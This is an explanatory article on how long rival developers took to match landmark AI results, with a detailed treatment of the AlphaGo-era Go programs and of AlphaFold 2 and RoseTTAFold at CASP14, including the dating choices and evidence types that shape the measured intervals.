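# How quickly rivals matched landmark AI results, from AlphaGo to reasoning models

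## What counts as matching an AI result, and how the interval is dated

A catch-up interval is the time between a landmark result in artificial intelligence and the first equal or better result by another developer. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the London laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than any earlier program, and the American company OpenAI published GPT-3, a program that writes text. OpenAI followed it with GPT-4 in 2023 and, in 2024, with o1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Other developers eventually caught up with all of these, but whether they now do so faster than before is disputed.

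The time rivals take to catch up matters to governments. In a 2024 report quoted by TIME, researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that keeps databases of AI models, said the lag between restricted and downloadable models gives time to assess new abilities before they are available to everyone. If the lag is shrinking, there is less time for that assessment. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is, estimating that downloadable models need half as long to catch up in each new generation.

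Estimates of how far rivals lag can differ widely without any of them being mistaken. The studies listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put downloadable models about three months behind the best models (October 2025), then four months (May 2026), then about seven on a test with photographs of half-built furniture (September 2026), then six to seven in cyber capabilities (October 2026). Some of the spread comes from the tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call the abilities of current systems "jagged", meaning that a system can do very well on hard tasks and fail on easier ones, so two models with similar scores on one test may score very differently on another. The rest comes from how researchers choose to define matching a result and which dates they use for the start and end of the interval.

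### Training, compute and access

AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and the language models all rely on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers choose the architecture (how many layers of arithmetic there are and how they connect), and training sets the parameters. The computer starts from random values, runs the network on a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and nudges every parameter in the direction that would reduce the error. Then it repeats this with the next batch, an enormous number of times. A language model such as GPT-3 trains by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge quantity of text. Strictly, "weights" are only one type of parameter (Epoch AI counts weights and biases together), but people in the field use the word for the whole set.

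Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For language models there is a handy approximation:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens the model trains on. Epoch AI's worked example is Llama 2 70B, which the American company Meta published in 2023. It has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives about $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. One can also start from the hardware: 1.72 million chip-hours at 40% of the chips' top speed comes to $7.7 \times 10^{23}$. That the two agree to within a tenth is about as good as it gets, because Meta documented this model unusually well. For most models compute is a rougher estimate.

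In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, a scoring rule grades the outcome (a game won, a sum done correctly), and training makes the choices that led to good outcomes more likely. AlphaGo improved this way by playing against versions of itself. Developers of language models use reinforcement learning after the initial training on text, in a phase they call post-training. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from this later phase, and from letting a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. The second technique complicates any claim of a match, because one model can now have several scores. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at four settings, from "low" to "xhigh", and a rival might match its score at "low" but fall far short of its score at "xhigh".

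Those scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them. The frontier at a given date is the best result publicly known by then. Cloutier and colleagues explain that a benchmark is built to distinguish between current models, but developers improve their scores until most are close together near the top, and the field then moves on to other benchmarks. Once a benchmark reaches that stage, equaling a landmark result on it shows little about a rival's ability.

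Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, either on a chat page or through an API (a connection that lets other programs send it requests). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Epoch AI divides open weights into those with no restrictions, those with some restrictions and those for non-commercial use only. It divides closed models into those with an API, those offered inside a hosted product and those the public cannot reach at all. The word "open" is contested. Meta describes its Llama models as open source, but TIME pointed out that they do not meet the definition the Open Source Initiative published in 2024. For dating an interval, whether the model can be downloaded matters much more than its licence.

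### Match, strict replication and open match

A match is an equal or better result on the same test by another developer, whatever the method. The rule is deliberately loose, so it includes rivals that used a different architecture, used ten times the compute, or trained their model on the landmark model's outputs (distillation).

A strict replication is much harder to achieve. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier finished for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in late 2022, requires the new developer to train a model from random starting values, with an architecture identical to the original's, and to score within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. Cottier concedes that the 2% is somewhat arbitrary. He based it partly on intuition and partly on one developer's description of its own copy as "comparable". Read literally, the rule also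 excludes a rival whose model beat the original by 10%, even though that rival was not behind.

Few developers try to replicate a landmark result exactly, since a laboratory with the money and staff to do so would usually rather build something better. Rethink Priorities lists replication as one of four ways an ability can reach a second group. In its case studies of models like GPT-3, the most common way was incremental research, in which developers make a small change to a known method and end up with something comparable or better. Under open publication, the original developer releases the model, and there is no catch-up interval, because no second developer has done any work. In multiple discovery, two groups reach the same result independently. The dates look the same as if the second group had been following the first, even though it would have reached the result at about the same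 time without the first group's work.

Benchmark scores contain some error, so deciding whether two models are equal requires a rule. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To decide whether an open-weight model has caught up with an older closed one, it resamples the benchmark results many times, recomputes both scores each time, and counts a match if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the draws. This rule is generous because it only requires that the closed model not be significantly better. Requiring the open-weight model to have a higher score outright would increase the average lag for January to May 2026 from four months to six, with the same models and release dates.

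An open match is a match whose trained model anyone can download. It can never come before the first match and may come much later, so one landmark often has two intervals. Cottier gave GPT-3 two, one ending with a better model and the other with a shared model of about equal quality. Researchers needed approval to download the shared model, so it falls slightly short of the definition. When a closed rival matches a result, we learn that a second company has the skill and the money, and customers get a second supplier. Both companies can still monitor how people use their models and cut off anyone who abuses them. After an open match, neither the original developer nor the follower has that control, because other people have copies of the weights that nobody can recall.

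### Four dates at each end

The interval can start on any of four dates: the internal date, when the system worked inside its laboratory; the announcement, when the developer told the public; the paper, which described the method; and public access, when outsiders could use the system through a service or as a download. The follower's result has the same four dates, and the interval can end on any of them.

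The dates given for a single model can be months apart, enough to affect the measured interval. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. Rethink Priorities notes that DeepMind's documentation dates one of its language models to December 2020. The paper describing it came out in December 2021. For o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, Epoch AI records a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a version release date of 16 April 2025, almost four months apart.

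An invented case shows what this does to an interval. Laboratory A has a system working on 1 January. It announces the system on 1 April, publishes a paper on 1 June and lets the public in on 1 July. Its rival, B, gets an equally good system working on 1 November, announces it on 1 December, publishes on 1 January of the following year and lets the public in on 1 March. Here is the interval in months for every choice of dates:

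| Clock starts at A's… | B's internal date | B's announcement | B's paper | B's public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| internal date | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| announcement | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| paper | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| public access | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

B's chief executive can truthfully say that B had a working version four months after A launched. A historian who counts from when A's records show it first had the result, until the public could use B's version, gets 14 months.

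Comparing like with like (internal date with internal date, paper with paper) narrows the range to between 7 and 10 months, and after that the right pair depends on the question. For how far ahead A really was, it is the two internal dates, 10 months. For how long customers waited for a second supplier, it is access to access, 8 months. To see how fast B reacted, one would start at A's announcement, when B learned that the thing was possible, and stop at B's internal date, which gives 7. (If B had needed A's paper to learn how to do it, 5 might be fairer.)

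Outsiders seldom know the internal dates, so most intervals run between public ones, which can understate a lead if the leader held its system back for longer than the follower did. Epoch AI's model database adds further imprecision because its single "Publication date" field may hold the date of publication, announcement or release. If its staff know only the month, they enter the 15th. If they know only the year, they enter 1 July, which can be six months off. An error of that size hardly matters over an interval of several years, but it could be larger than a four-month lag.

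### The kinds of evidence

No one kind of evidence covers all five landmarks, and each kind can establish something different:

- Game results, between programs or against professional players, establish how strong a program was on a known day against a known opponent.
- Blind prediction tests, in which the organisers hold back the answers until every entry is in, establish that the entrants faced the same problems and could not have trained on the solutions.
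- A documented case study, with dates from papers and interviews with researchers, can establish why followers needed as long as they did, for one landmark.
- Rankings built from votes, where people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote which, establish what users preferred at a given time.
- Scores that developers publish establish the day on which a rival claimed a match, under conditions the rival chose.
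- Index series such as the ECI establish an average lag over many models and whether it is moving, subject to the rule for "equal".
- Private benchmarks, whose makers do not publish the questions, can establish whether a match on public tests holds up on questions the model is unlikely to have trained on.
- Cost data establish what a follower spent and how much it could copy, which is the best clue to whether the next follower could be as quick.

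## Games and open rebuilds: AlphaGo and the Go programs that followed

AlphaGo is the oldest of the five landmarks. DeepMind never entered it against the programs that came after it, so the dates when rivals caught up are based on games among those programs and games against human professionals. Direct matches should have given cleaner evidence than is available for the other landmarks, because wins can be counted.

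### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly $250^{150}$ (about $10^{360}$) possible games, too many for any computer to check. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that Go programs had stayed at the level of strong amateurs for years, and that experts thought grandmaster strength was at least ten years away.

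*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind used two neural networks to reduce the search. One of them, the policy network, takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it picked the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning, in which the network played older copies of itself, and the improved network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only on human games.

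The value network takes a position and outputs one number, an estimate of who will win. DeepMind first trained it on whole human games, but consecutive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its error was 0.19 on games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each, which brought the error to 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones.

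The third part, the tree search, uses both networks. Before each move AlphaGo runs a large number of simulations, each of which follows one line of moves and replies from the current position. At every step of the line it takes the move $a$ that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $s$ is the position, $Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, $P$ is the policy network's probability for it and $N$ is the number of times simulations have already taken it. A move with a high probability gets an early try. The bonus $u$ shrinks with every visit, so after a while only moves with good results still attract simulations. When a line runs into a position that is new to the tree, AlphaGo scores it with the value network and also by a rollout, in which a much faster and cruder policy plays the game to its end. It averages the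 two scores and uses the average to update $Q$ for every move along the line. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

Training AlphaGo took fairly little computing power. One run used 50 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most neural networks run) for about four weeks, or roughly four GPU-years. The strongest version needed more hardware to play than to train, using 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs.

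AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional (9-dan is the highest rank), by five games to none between 5 and 9 October 2015. Fan won two of the five faster informal games they played on the same days. DeepMind kept the result private for more than three months, until *Nature* published the paper on 28 January 2016. From 9 to 15 March 2016, a stronger version played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in Seoul and won 4–1. The time a rival took to match AlphaGo can be measured from any of these three dates, of which the Fan match is the closest to when DeepMind had the result internally.

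### Fine Art and DeepZenGo, 2016 to 2017

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, started almost at once. Liu Yongsheng, who led the team, told the technology news site Synced in March 2017 that a Tencent vice-president had messaged him on 28 January 2016, the date on that issue of *Nature*, to ask whether he felt confident about building a Go program. Liu knew little about the subject and read up on it over the Chinese New Year holiday. A first version, about as good as a mid-level amateur, ran on 4 March. Tencent set up a project at the end of the month and later named the program Fine Art. Liu said the overall design more or less followed the one in *Nature*.

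Fine Art passed the level of advanced amateurs by the end of June. On 23 August it beat a professional for the first time, on Fox Go, Tencent's online Go site. It beat the world champion Jiang Weijie on 2 November, and on 19 November it split two games with Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Nine days later it won five of six games against Park Junghwan, the best player in South Korea. Its record up to 9 March 2017 was 406 wins and 128 losses. From mid-February it was winning about 90% of its games against national and world champions, and it eventually won several online games against Ke Jie.

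On 19 March 2017 Fine Art beat DeepZenGo in the final of the UEC Cup, a yearly tournament in Tokyo for Go programs. DeepZenGo was the Japanese program Zen with neural networks added. The original Zen had been one of the strongest commercial programs before AlphaGo, but AlphaGo was far stronger. In a tournament that DeepMind ran for the 2016 paper, AlphaGo gave Zen four free stones and still won 86% of their games. A year later Liu spoke of DeepZenGo's "great win rate against professional players" and said the first hundred moves of both its games against Fine Art were even.

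Fine Art was the best of 30 programs at the two-day UEC Cup, but AlphaGo was not among them because DeepMind had declined the invitation. The final was also quick, with 196 moves in 29 minutes, whereas Lee Sedol had two hours for his own moves alone in each game against AlphaGo.

The games against people are easier to compare with AlphaGo's, since AlphaGo played people too. By November 2016 Fine Art could win games against players of Lee Sedol's caliber. But Synced does not report the time limits, which can affect results a good deal, as AlphaGo's 5–0 and 3–2 scores against the same opponent in the same week suggest. A professional probably also tries harder in a televised match for a million dollars than in a casual game online. The 406–128 record covers many versions of the program and opponents of very different strength, so it cannot be converted into a rating.

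Fine Art and AlphaGo can be roughly compared because both played on Fox Go. From 29 December 2016 to 4 January 2017, DeepMind ran a new version, AlphaGo Master, under an assumed name on Fox Go and another server. It won all 60 of its games against professionals, including three against Ke Jie. A program that wins each game with probability $p$ has a $p^{60}$ chance of winning 60 in a row, which is below 5% unless $p$ is at least about 0.95. Fine Art's win rate a few weeks later was lower, at 90%. So Fine Art had probably matched the AlphaGo of March 2016 by about February 2017, but DeepMind had a stronger program by then.

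### AlphaGo Zero and training without human games

Master still started from human games, as Fine Art did. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, 19 October 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. It used one network instead of two, which output both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner, and it had no rollouts.

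Training works because a search picks better moves than the bare network does. AlphaGo Zero plays a game against itself and runs a search before each move. For every position it stores the search's move probabilities $\pi$ and the eventual winner $z$. Training then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the network's own probabilities $p$ move towards $\pi$ and its estimate $v$ moves towards $z$, by minimising

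$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong guesses about the winner, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The last keeps the parameters small, which guards against memorising the training data. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days and 4.9 million games it beat that program 100–0. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against Master. Silver and colleagues rated all the versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The AlphaGo that played Fan Hui was rated 3,144, the one that played Lee 3,739, Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. These are DeepMind's own measurements, from games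 between its own programs. In December 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which used a simpler form of the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. It generated its training games on 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs, chips built for neural networks).

### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

DeepMind released neither the code nor the trained networks, but several groups used the papers to rebuild the program in public.

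Gian-Carlo Pascutto released the code for Leela Zero before the end of 2017, within eleven weeks of the AlphaGo Zero paper. He had far less hardware than DeepMind, so volunteers generated the training games on their own computers. In 2018 other volunteers adapted the code for chess as Leela Chess Zero, a rebuild of the chess part of AlphaZero. Leela Zero kept improving for years, and no single date marks when it became stronger than the best humans. In April 2018, when Facebook's researchers chose it as the opponent for their own program, it was the strongest Go program that anyone could download.

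Facebook released that program, ELF OpenGo, on 2 May 2018. Tian and Zitnick (2018) wrote in the announcement, *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, that the work had started "earlier this year", so it took four months at most. ELF OpenGo reused the part of DarkForest that handles the rules. DarkForest was an earlier Facebook Go program and the runner-up at the 2016 UEC Cup. Facebook published ELF OpenGo's code and trained model under a permissive licence, which makes it an open match as defined earlier, unlike Fine Art and DeepZenGo, which stayed closed.

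*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) is nearly a strict replication of AlphaZero's method. The Facebook team reports that its main training run used 2,000 GPUs to play games and eight more to train the network. The run produced about 20 million games in 16 days, and the team judges that the program had passed human level after nine. DeepMind's papers left out several settings, including the constant that controls how much the search explores, so the team had to find workable values by experiment. It is harder to establish whether the program is as strong as DeepMind's, because no outsider could play against AlphaGo Zero.

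Facebook tested ELF OpenGo against four of the thirty highest-ranked players in the world: Kim Ji-seok (third), Shin Jin-seo (fifth), Park Yeonghun (23rd) and Choi Cheolhan (30th). Each played five games. The program ran on a single GPU, took 50 seconds per move and did not calculate during its opponents' turns, while the professionals could think for as long as they liked. Most games took three to four hours, and one took more than six. Facebook paid the players and offered a significant bonus for a win, but ELF OpenGo won all 20 games.

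The arithmetic that applied to Master's 60 games applies here:

$$p^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.86$$

With 95% confidence, ELF OpenGo would win at least 86% of games against such opponents, a lead of more than 300 Elo points. By the same standard, AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol is compatible with a chance of winning as low as 34% per game. The claim that ELF OpenGo was stronger than the best humans therefore had better statistical support than the same claim about AlphaGo.

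The calculation treats the 20 games as independent, which is not quite right. Four people played them all, and a player who found a dependable weakness could have used it again in the next game. In some games the program's estimate of its own chances dropped suddenly. Tian and colleagues mention that one cause was ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early and that the program never fully mastered. The professionals got ahead this way several times but could not hold the advantage.

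On the day of release, the record against professionals was 14–0, which supports a winning chance of only 81% or better. The 20–0 record appears in the later paper. The model that played these games was a prototype from April 2018, not the product of the 2,000-GPU run. Nobody can reproduce the prototype because the team changed its code during training, and the team did not disclose what it cost. The model from the main run is about 150 Elo points stronger, but no professional has an official record against it.

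Facebook's announcement also shows why outside checks on published match scores are useful. It first gave a score of 200–0 against Leela Zero. The next day the team found that a flaw in their set-up had given Leela Zero less time than intended, and a fair rerun ended 198–2. The 2019 paper reports a longer series, 980–18, and Facebook's program was the stronger one in all three results.

Tian and colleagues call their model "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of the same size, and the caution is justified. Master won all 60 of its games against professionals, then lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero. Results against humans could not have separated those two programs, so ELF OpenGo's clean sweep against humans does not show how it ranks among programs that strong.

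### The intervals

The table gives the interval between each pair of dates that it makes some sense to compare. The intervals, in months, are calculated from the dates above, except in the sixth row, where only the month of each event is known.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Months |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, 9 October 2015 | Fine Art first beats a professional, 23 August 2016 | 10.5 |
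| AlphaGo paper, 28 January 2016 | Fine Art first beats a professional, 23 August 2016 | 6.8 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 15 March 2016 | Fine Art and Ke Jie win one game each, 19 November 2016 | 8.2 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 15 March 2016 | Fine Art starts winning about 90% against champions, 14 February 2017 | 11.0 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 15 March 2016 | Fine Art and DeepZenGo meet in the UEC Cup final, 19 March 2017 | 12.1 |
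| DeepMind submits the AlphaGo Zero paper, April 2017 | Facebook trains its prototype, April 2018 | about 12 |
| AlphaGo Zero paper, 19 October 2017 | Facebook releases ELF OpenGo, 2 May 2018 | 6.4 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 15 March 2016 | Facebook releases ELF OpenGo, 2 May 2018 | 25.6 |

For the first wave, a reasonable range is eight to twelve months after the Seoul match. Eleven is the best single estimate, because a 90% record against champions is closer to Lee's 4–1 defeat than a drawn pair of online games is. DeepZenGo was at least close to Fine Art by the final in March 2017, but it has no dated series of its own against professionals, so twelve months is only a rough estimate for it.

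The second wave took about half a year from paper to public release in 2018. That is no longer than some recent estimates for language models, and a later section discusses this comparison. Facebook had an experienced team and was copying a published method, and DeepMind had already shown that self-play worked, so Facebook did not risk pursuing an approach that could not succeed.

DeepMind's actual lead was longer than six months. It submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper to *Nature* in April 2017, so it had the result by then, about a year before Facebook had a working prototype. The gap between the public dates is half as long because the journal took six months to publish the paper, while Facebook published its program within weeks. An open program took more than two years to match the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. That is the relevant interval for someone who only wanted a free program stronger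 than any professional, however it worked.

### KataGo and the fall in cost

By early 2019 there were three more open programs about as strong as Leela Zero (PhoenixGo, AQ and MiniGo), according to Tian and colleagues, as well as closed ones such as Golaxy. The main remaining obstacle was the computing power needed for training. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street reduced it in 2019 with KataGo, an open program that also learns from self-play, starting from random moves.

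Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that KataGo passed the strength of ELF OpenGo's final model after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the type Facebook had used, or 1.4 GPU-years. He puts ELF OpenGo's run at about 74 GPU-years, roughly 50 times as much, and AlphaZero's main Go run at 41 TPU-years. Tian and colleagues estimated that one of their GPUs generated moves about half as fast as one of DeepMind's TPUs. If so, DeepMind and Facebook used roughly the same amount of computation, and Wu used far less than either.

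Several changes contributed to KataGo's efficiency, and two are easy to follow. In AlphaZero's training, learning who wins requires many games, because each game yields a single result, but learning good moves requires a long search at every turn, so each game takes more computation. KataGo runs a long search on only a quarter of its turns, trains on those, and plays the others quickly, so it gets through more games for the same computation. It also learns more from each finished game. AlphaZero's network learns only who won, while KataGo's also predicts the final score and which player ends up owning each point of the board. If the network misjudged one corner, the correction applies to that corner, and it doesn't have to work out where it went wrong from the game's result alone.

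Part of the saving in computation is specific to Go, since most other tasks have no equivalent of board ownership, and KataGo also receives some game-specific inputs that AlphaZero did without. Wu argues that the general techniques could carry over to other kinds of reinforcement learning. He could also build on what his predecessors had published, including the final size of their networks. The saving affects how quickly a result can be matched because it lets individuals attempt work that once required a company with thousands of chips. Wu mentions that several people have used his code to train a program from nothing to strong or top amateur level on a single GPU within days.

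## Blind prediction tests: AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

DeepMind chose which opponents AlphaGo played, and it measured AlphaGo Zero only against its own programs. It entered its protein program, AlphaFold 2, in a test that outsiders set and marked, alongside more than ninety other research groups. DeepMind's lead is therefore easier to date and measure for proteins than for Go.

### From sequence to shape

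A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell. The order of the amino acids (the sequence) is easy to read because a gene specifies it, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years for a single protein. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the paper that describes AlphaFold 2, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report that about 100,000 proteins had known structures, compared with billions of known sequences.

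Computing the fold from physics alone was too hard, so from about 2010 researchers relied more on evolutionary evidence. As *Starting at Go* explains, two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as proteins evolve, even if they are far apart along the chain. A program can line up the sequences of related proteins in a table, called a multiple sequence alignment, and look for columns that vary together, which suggest which parts of the chain are in contact. It can also use a related protein's structure as a template if that structure is already known.

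### The CASP test

The standard test is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were among the assessors in 2020, write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that CASP began because several groups in the early 1990s had reported rapid progress that did not hold up in practical use. Some of the successes may have been "postdiction", where the predictors already knew the structure.

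CASP's organisers therefore collect proteins whose structures laboratories are about to solve, or have solved but not yet made public, and give the entrants only the sequences. Teams usually have three weeks to submit predictions and automatic servers have 72 hours, according to the organisers' overview of the 2020 round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). Independent assessors, who know each group only by a number, compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

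The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one as closely as they can, then look at one carbon atom (the alpha carbon) in each amino acid and measure how far it is from its true position:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_d$ is the percentage of these atoms within $d$ ångströms of where they should be. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Suppose a prediction places 60% of the atoms within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å. Its score is $(60+80+95+100)/4 \approx 84$. If one section is badly wrong, the prediction loses only the points for that section, so a partly correct prediction still scores better than one that is wrong throughout.

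Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scale. A score of about 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too. They put the accuracy of an experiment at about 95, while Kryshtafovych and colleagues put it at about 90, because experiments also contain errors and a perfect 100 is highly unlikely.

A developer that reports its own score can publish it whenever it likes, but a good prediction in CASP shows that the system worked by the day the prediction was submitted. This gives outsiders a reliable latest date for the internal result, which they almost never have. But CASP runs only every other year, so a rival that catches up between rounds cannot be compared with the landmark system on new proteins until the next round.

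### AlphaFold 2's result in 2020

The first version of AlphaFold ranked first in the 2018 round, but it had the best model for only about a third of the targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that by 2020 other groups had passed its 2018 level, and even the automatic servers had roughly matched the best 2018 results. Rivals therefore took at most two years to match the first AlphaFold, though the exact date can't be determined from CASP results.

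DeepMind entered a completely new system in the 2020 round, CASP14, and made its predictions between May and July. CASP's organisers announced the result on 30 November in *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). Smith (2020) reported that week in *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* that AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT of 92.4, and 87.0 on the hardest targets.

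Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, report that AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on 58 of 92 protein domains (sections that fold as a unit). Its median error in backbone position was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method. Another group made a better prediction for only four targets. The assessors ranked groups by adding up how far each group's predictions stood above the average entry, and AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 to the runner-up's 90.8.

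Group 427's predictions were so good that at an online meeting in August 2020 the assessor Nick Grishin said the group, whose identity the assessors did not yet know, was either close to solving the problem or had cheated. Lupas's team had X-ray data for a membrane protein whose structure it had failed to solve for almost a decade, so nobody could have known the answer. Group 427's model let the team solve it readily. The other groups' models had the right overall fold but too many local errors to help.

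A strict comparison with later programs has to allow for the human help AlphaFold 2 had. DeepMind entered it in the category for human teams, and a researcher checked each prediction. Almost all the predictions came from the automated system unchanged, but the team intervened on a few difficult targets. For example, it predicted parts of a chain of 2,180 amino acids separately and fed them back in as templates. DeepMind also improved the program while the test was running. Jumper and colleagues report that the final version reaches equivalent accuracy without intervention.

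### What the Baker laboratory had to work from

David Baker's group at the University of Washington came second. The group had its own strong prediction program, trRosetta, and now wanted to know whether a university could match DeepMind's accuracy.

Baker's group had little information about how AlphaFold 2 worked. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, had a half-hour slot in CASP's programme on 1 December 2020, and DeepMind had supplied a short abstract, as CASP entrants do. It had not published a paper or code, and outsiders did not know when it would. Physics Today's *Deep learning opens up protein sciences next frontiers* describes Minkyung Baek, who led the work in Baker's group, as having "only a rough idea of the model's architecture".

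That rough idea still contained a good deal. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five features that DeepMind disclosed at the conference:

- AlphaFold 2 took in the alignment itself, where earlier programs first reduced it to statistics.
- It used attention, a mechanism by which a network learns which other positions matter for the one it is working on. This suits amino acids that are far apart on the chain but close in space.
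- It kept two sets of numbers, one for the sequences and one for the distances between pairs of amino acids, and passed information back and forth between them.
- Its last stage adjusted the positions of the atoms directly, with arithmetic that works the same way however the molecule is turned.
- DeepMind trained the whole network together, so that an error in the final shape changed every parameter back to the input.

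The list omits some important details, including self-distillation. DeepMind used a trained network to predict about 350,000 structures, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and real structures. Jumper and colleagues found that this improved accuracy considerably. The Baker group also had to work out how to connect the parts, and it tried many different arrangements.

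### Three tracks instead of two

The group's first new network had two tracks, like AlphaFold 2, one for the sequence alignment and one for a map of distances between amino acids. The network performed considerably better than trRosetta, but the group thought a closer connection to the protein's three-dimensional shape would help, so it added a third track for the positions of the backbone in space.

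In the resulting program, RoseTTAFold, all three tracks exchange information throughout the calculation, so an estimate of the shape can change how the network processes the alignment, which in turn can change the distances. AlphaFold 2 introduces the coordinates after the network has processed the sequences and distances, although it also feeds the output back through the network several times. Baek and colleagues trained their two-track and three-track networks on identical data, and the three-track network was more accurate. This is evidence that the third track improved their own design, but it does not show that three tracks are better than DeepMind's two.

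The group did not have enough computer memory to train on large proteins whole, so it trained on two separate stretches of the chain at a time, 260 amino acids in all, and later averaged the predictions from many such pieces. It turned the averages into a structure in two ways. One used pyRosetta, an existing modelling program that also fills in the side chains (the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the backbone). The other used a final network layer to produce the backbone directly. The pyRosetta version was more accurate.

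RoseTTAFold is therefore an independent design that used DeepMind's published hints, rather than a strict replication, which would require the same architecture. Tencent's Fine Art similarly followed the outline of the AlphaGo paper, but Tencent had a full paper to work from.

### RoseTTAFold fell short

In one of two tests, Baek and colleagues ran RoseTTAFold on the CASP14 targets. It clearly beat their own 2020 entry and the others they compared, but it was, in their words, "still not as good as AlphaFold2". The test was not blind, because they ran the program after the round had ended. They could also compare designs on these targets and keep the best, which would tend to inflate the chosen design's score.

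The blind evidence for RoseTTAFold comes from CAMEO, a test that sends servers the sequences of newly solved proteins each week before the structures are public. RoseTTAFold entered on 15 May 2021. Over the next five weeks, it did better than all the other servers in the comparison on 69 targets of medium or high difficulty. AlphaFold 2 was not one of those servers, and RoseTTAFold's separate comparison with it was not blind.

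Baek and colleagues suggest three reasons for the remaining gap: their hardware limited the size of the model, DeepMind may have had a better architecture or training objective, and DeepMind used far more computation for each prediction. At the conference, DeepMind had described using several GPUs for days on one protein, whereas RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one gaming GPU, after some 90 minutes of database searches. The third reason now looks weaker, because Jumper and colleagues later found that AlphaFold 2 was as accurate, or very nearly, without running part of its calculation eight times. Without that repetition, it took about a minute on one GPU for a protein of 384 amino acids.

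Accounts further from the data described RoseTTAFold's accuracy more generously. The preprint, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track network*, appeared on 15 June 2021 and claims accuracies "approaching" DeepMind's. The next day a user of the Baker laboratory's forum passed on structure-prediction researcher Mohammed AlQuraishi's comment that the gains were impressive "if not quite yet at AlphaFold2 level". A month later the university's press office wrote in UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* that the group had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance. A later survey of modelling programs, *Comprehensive assessment of protein loop modeling programs on large-scale datasets*, describes the accuracy as "comparable". The group's own measurements show that RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 after six and a half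 months but did not match it.

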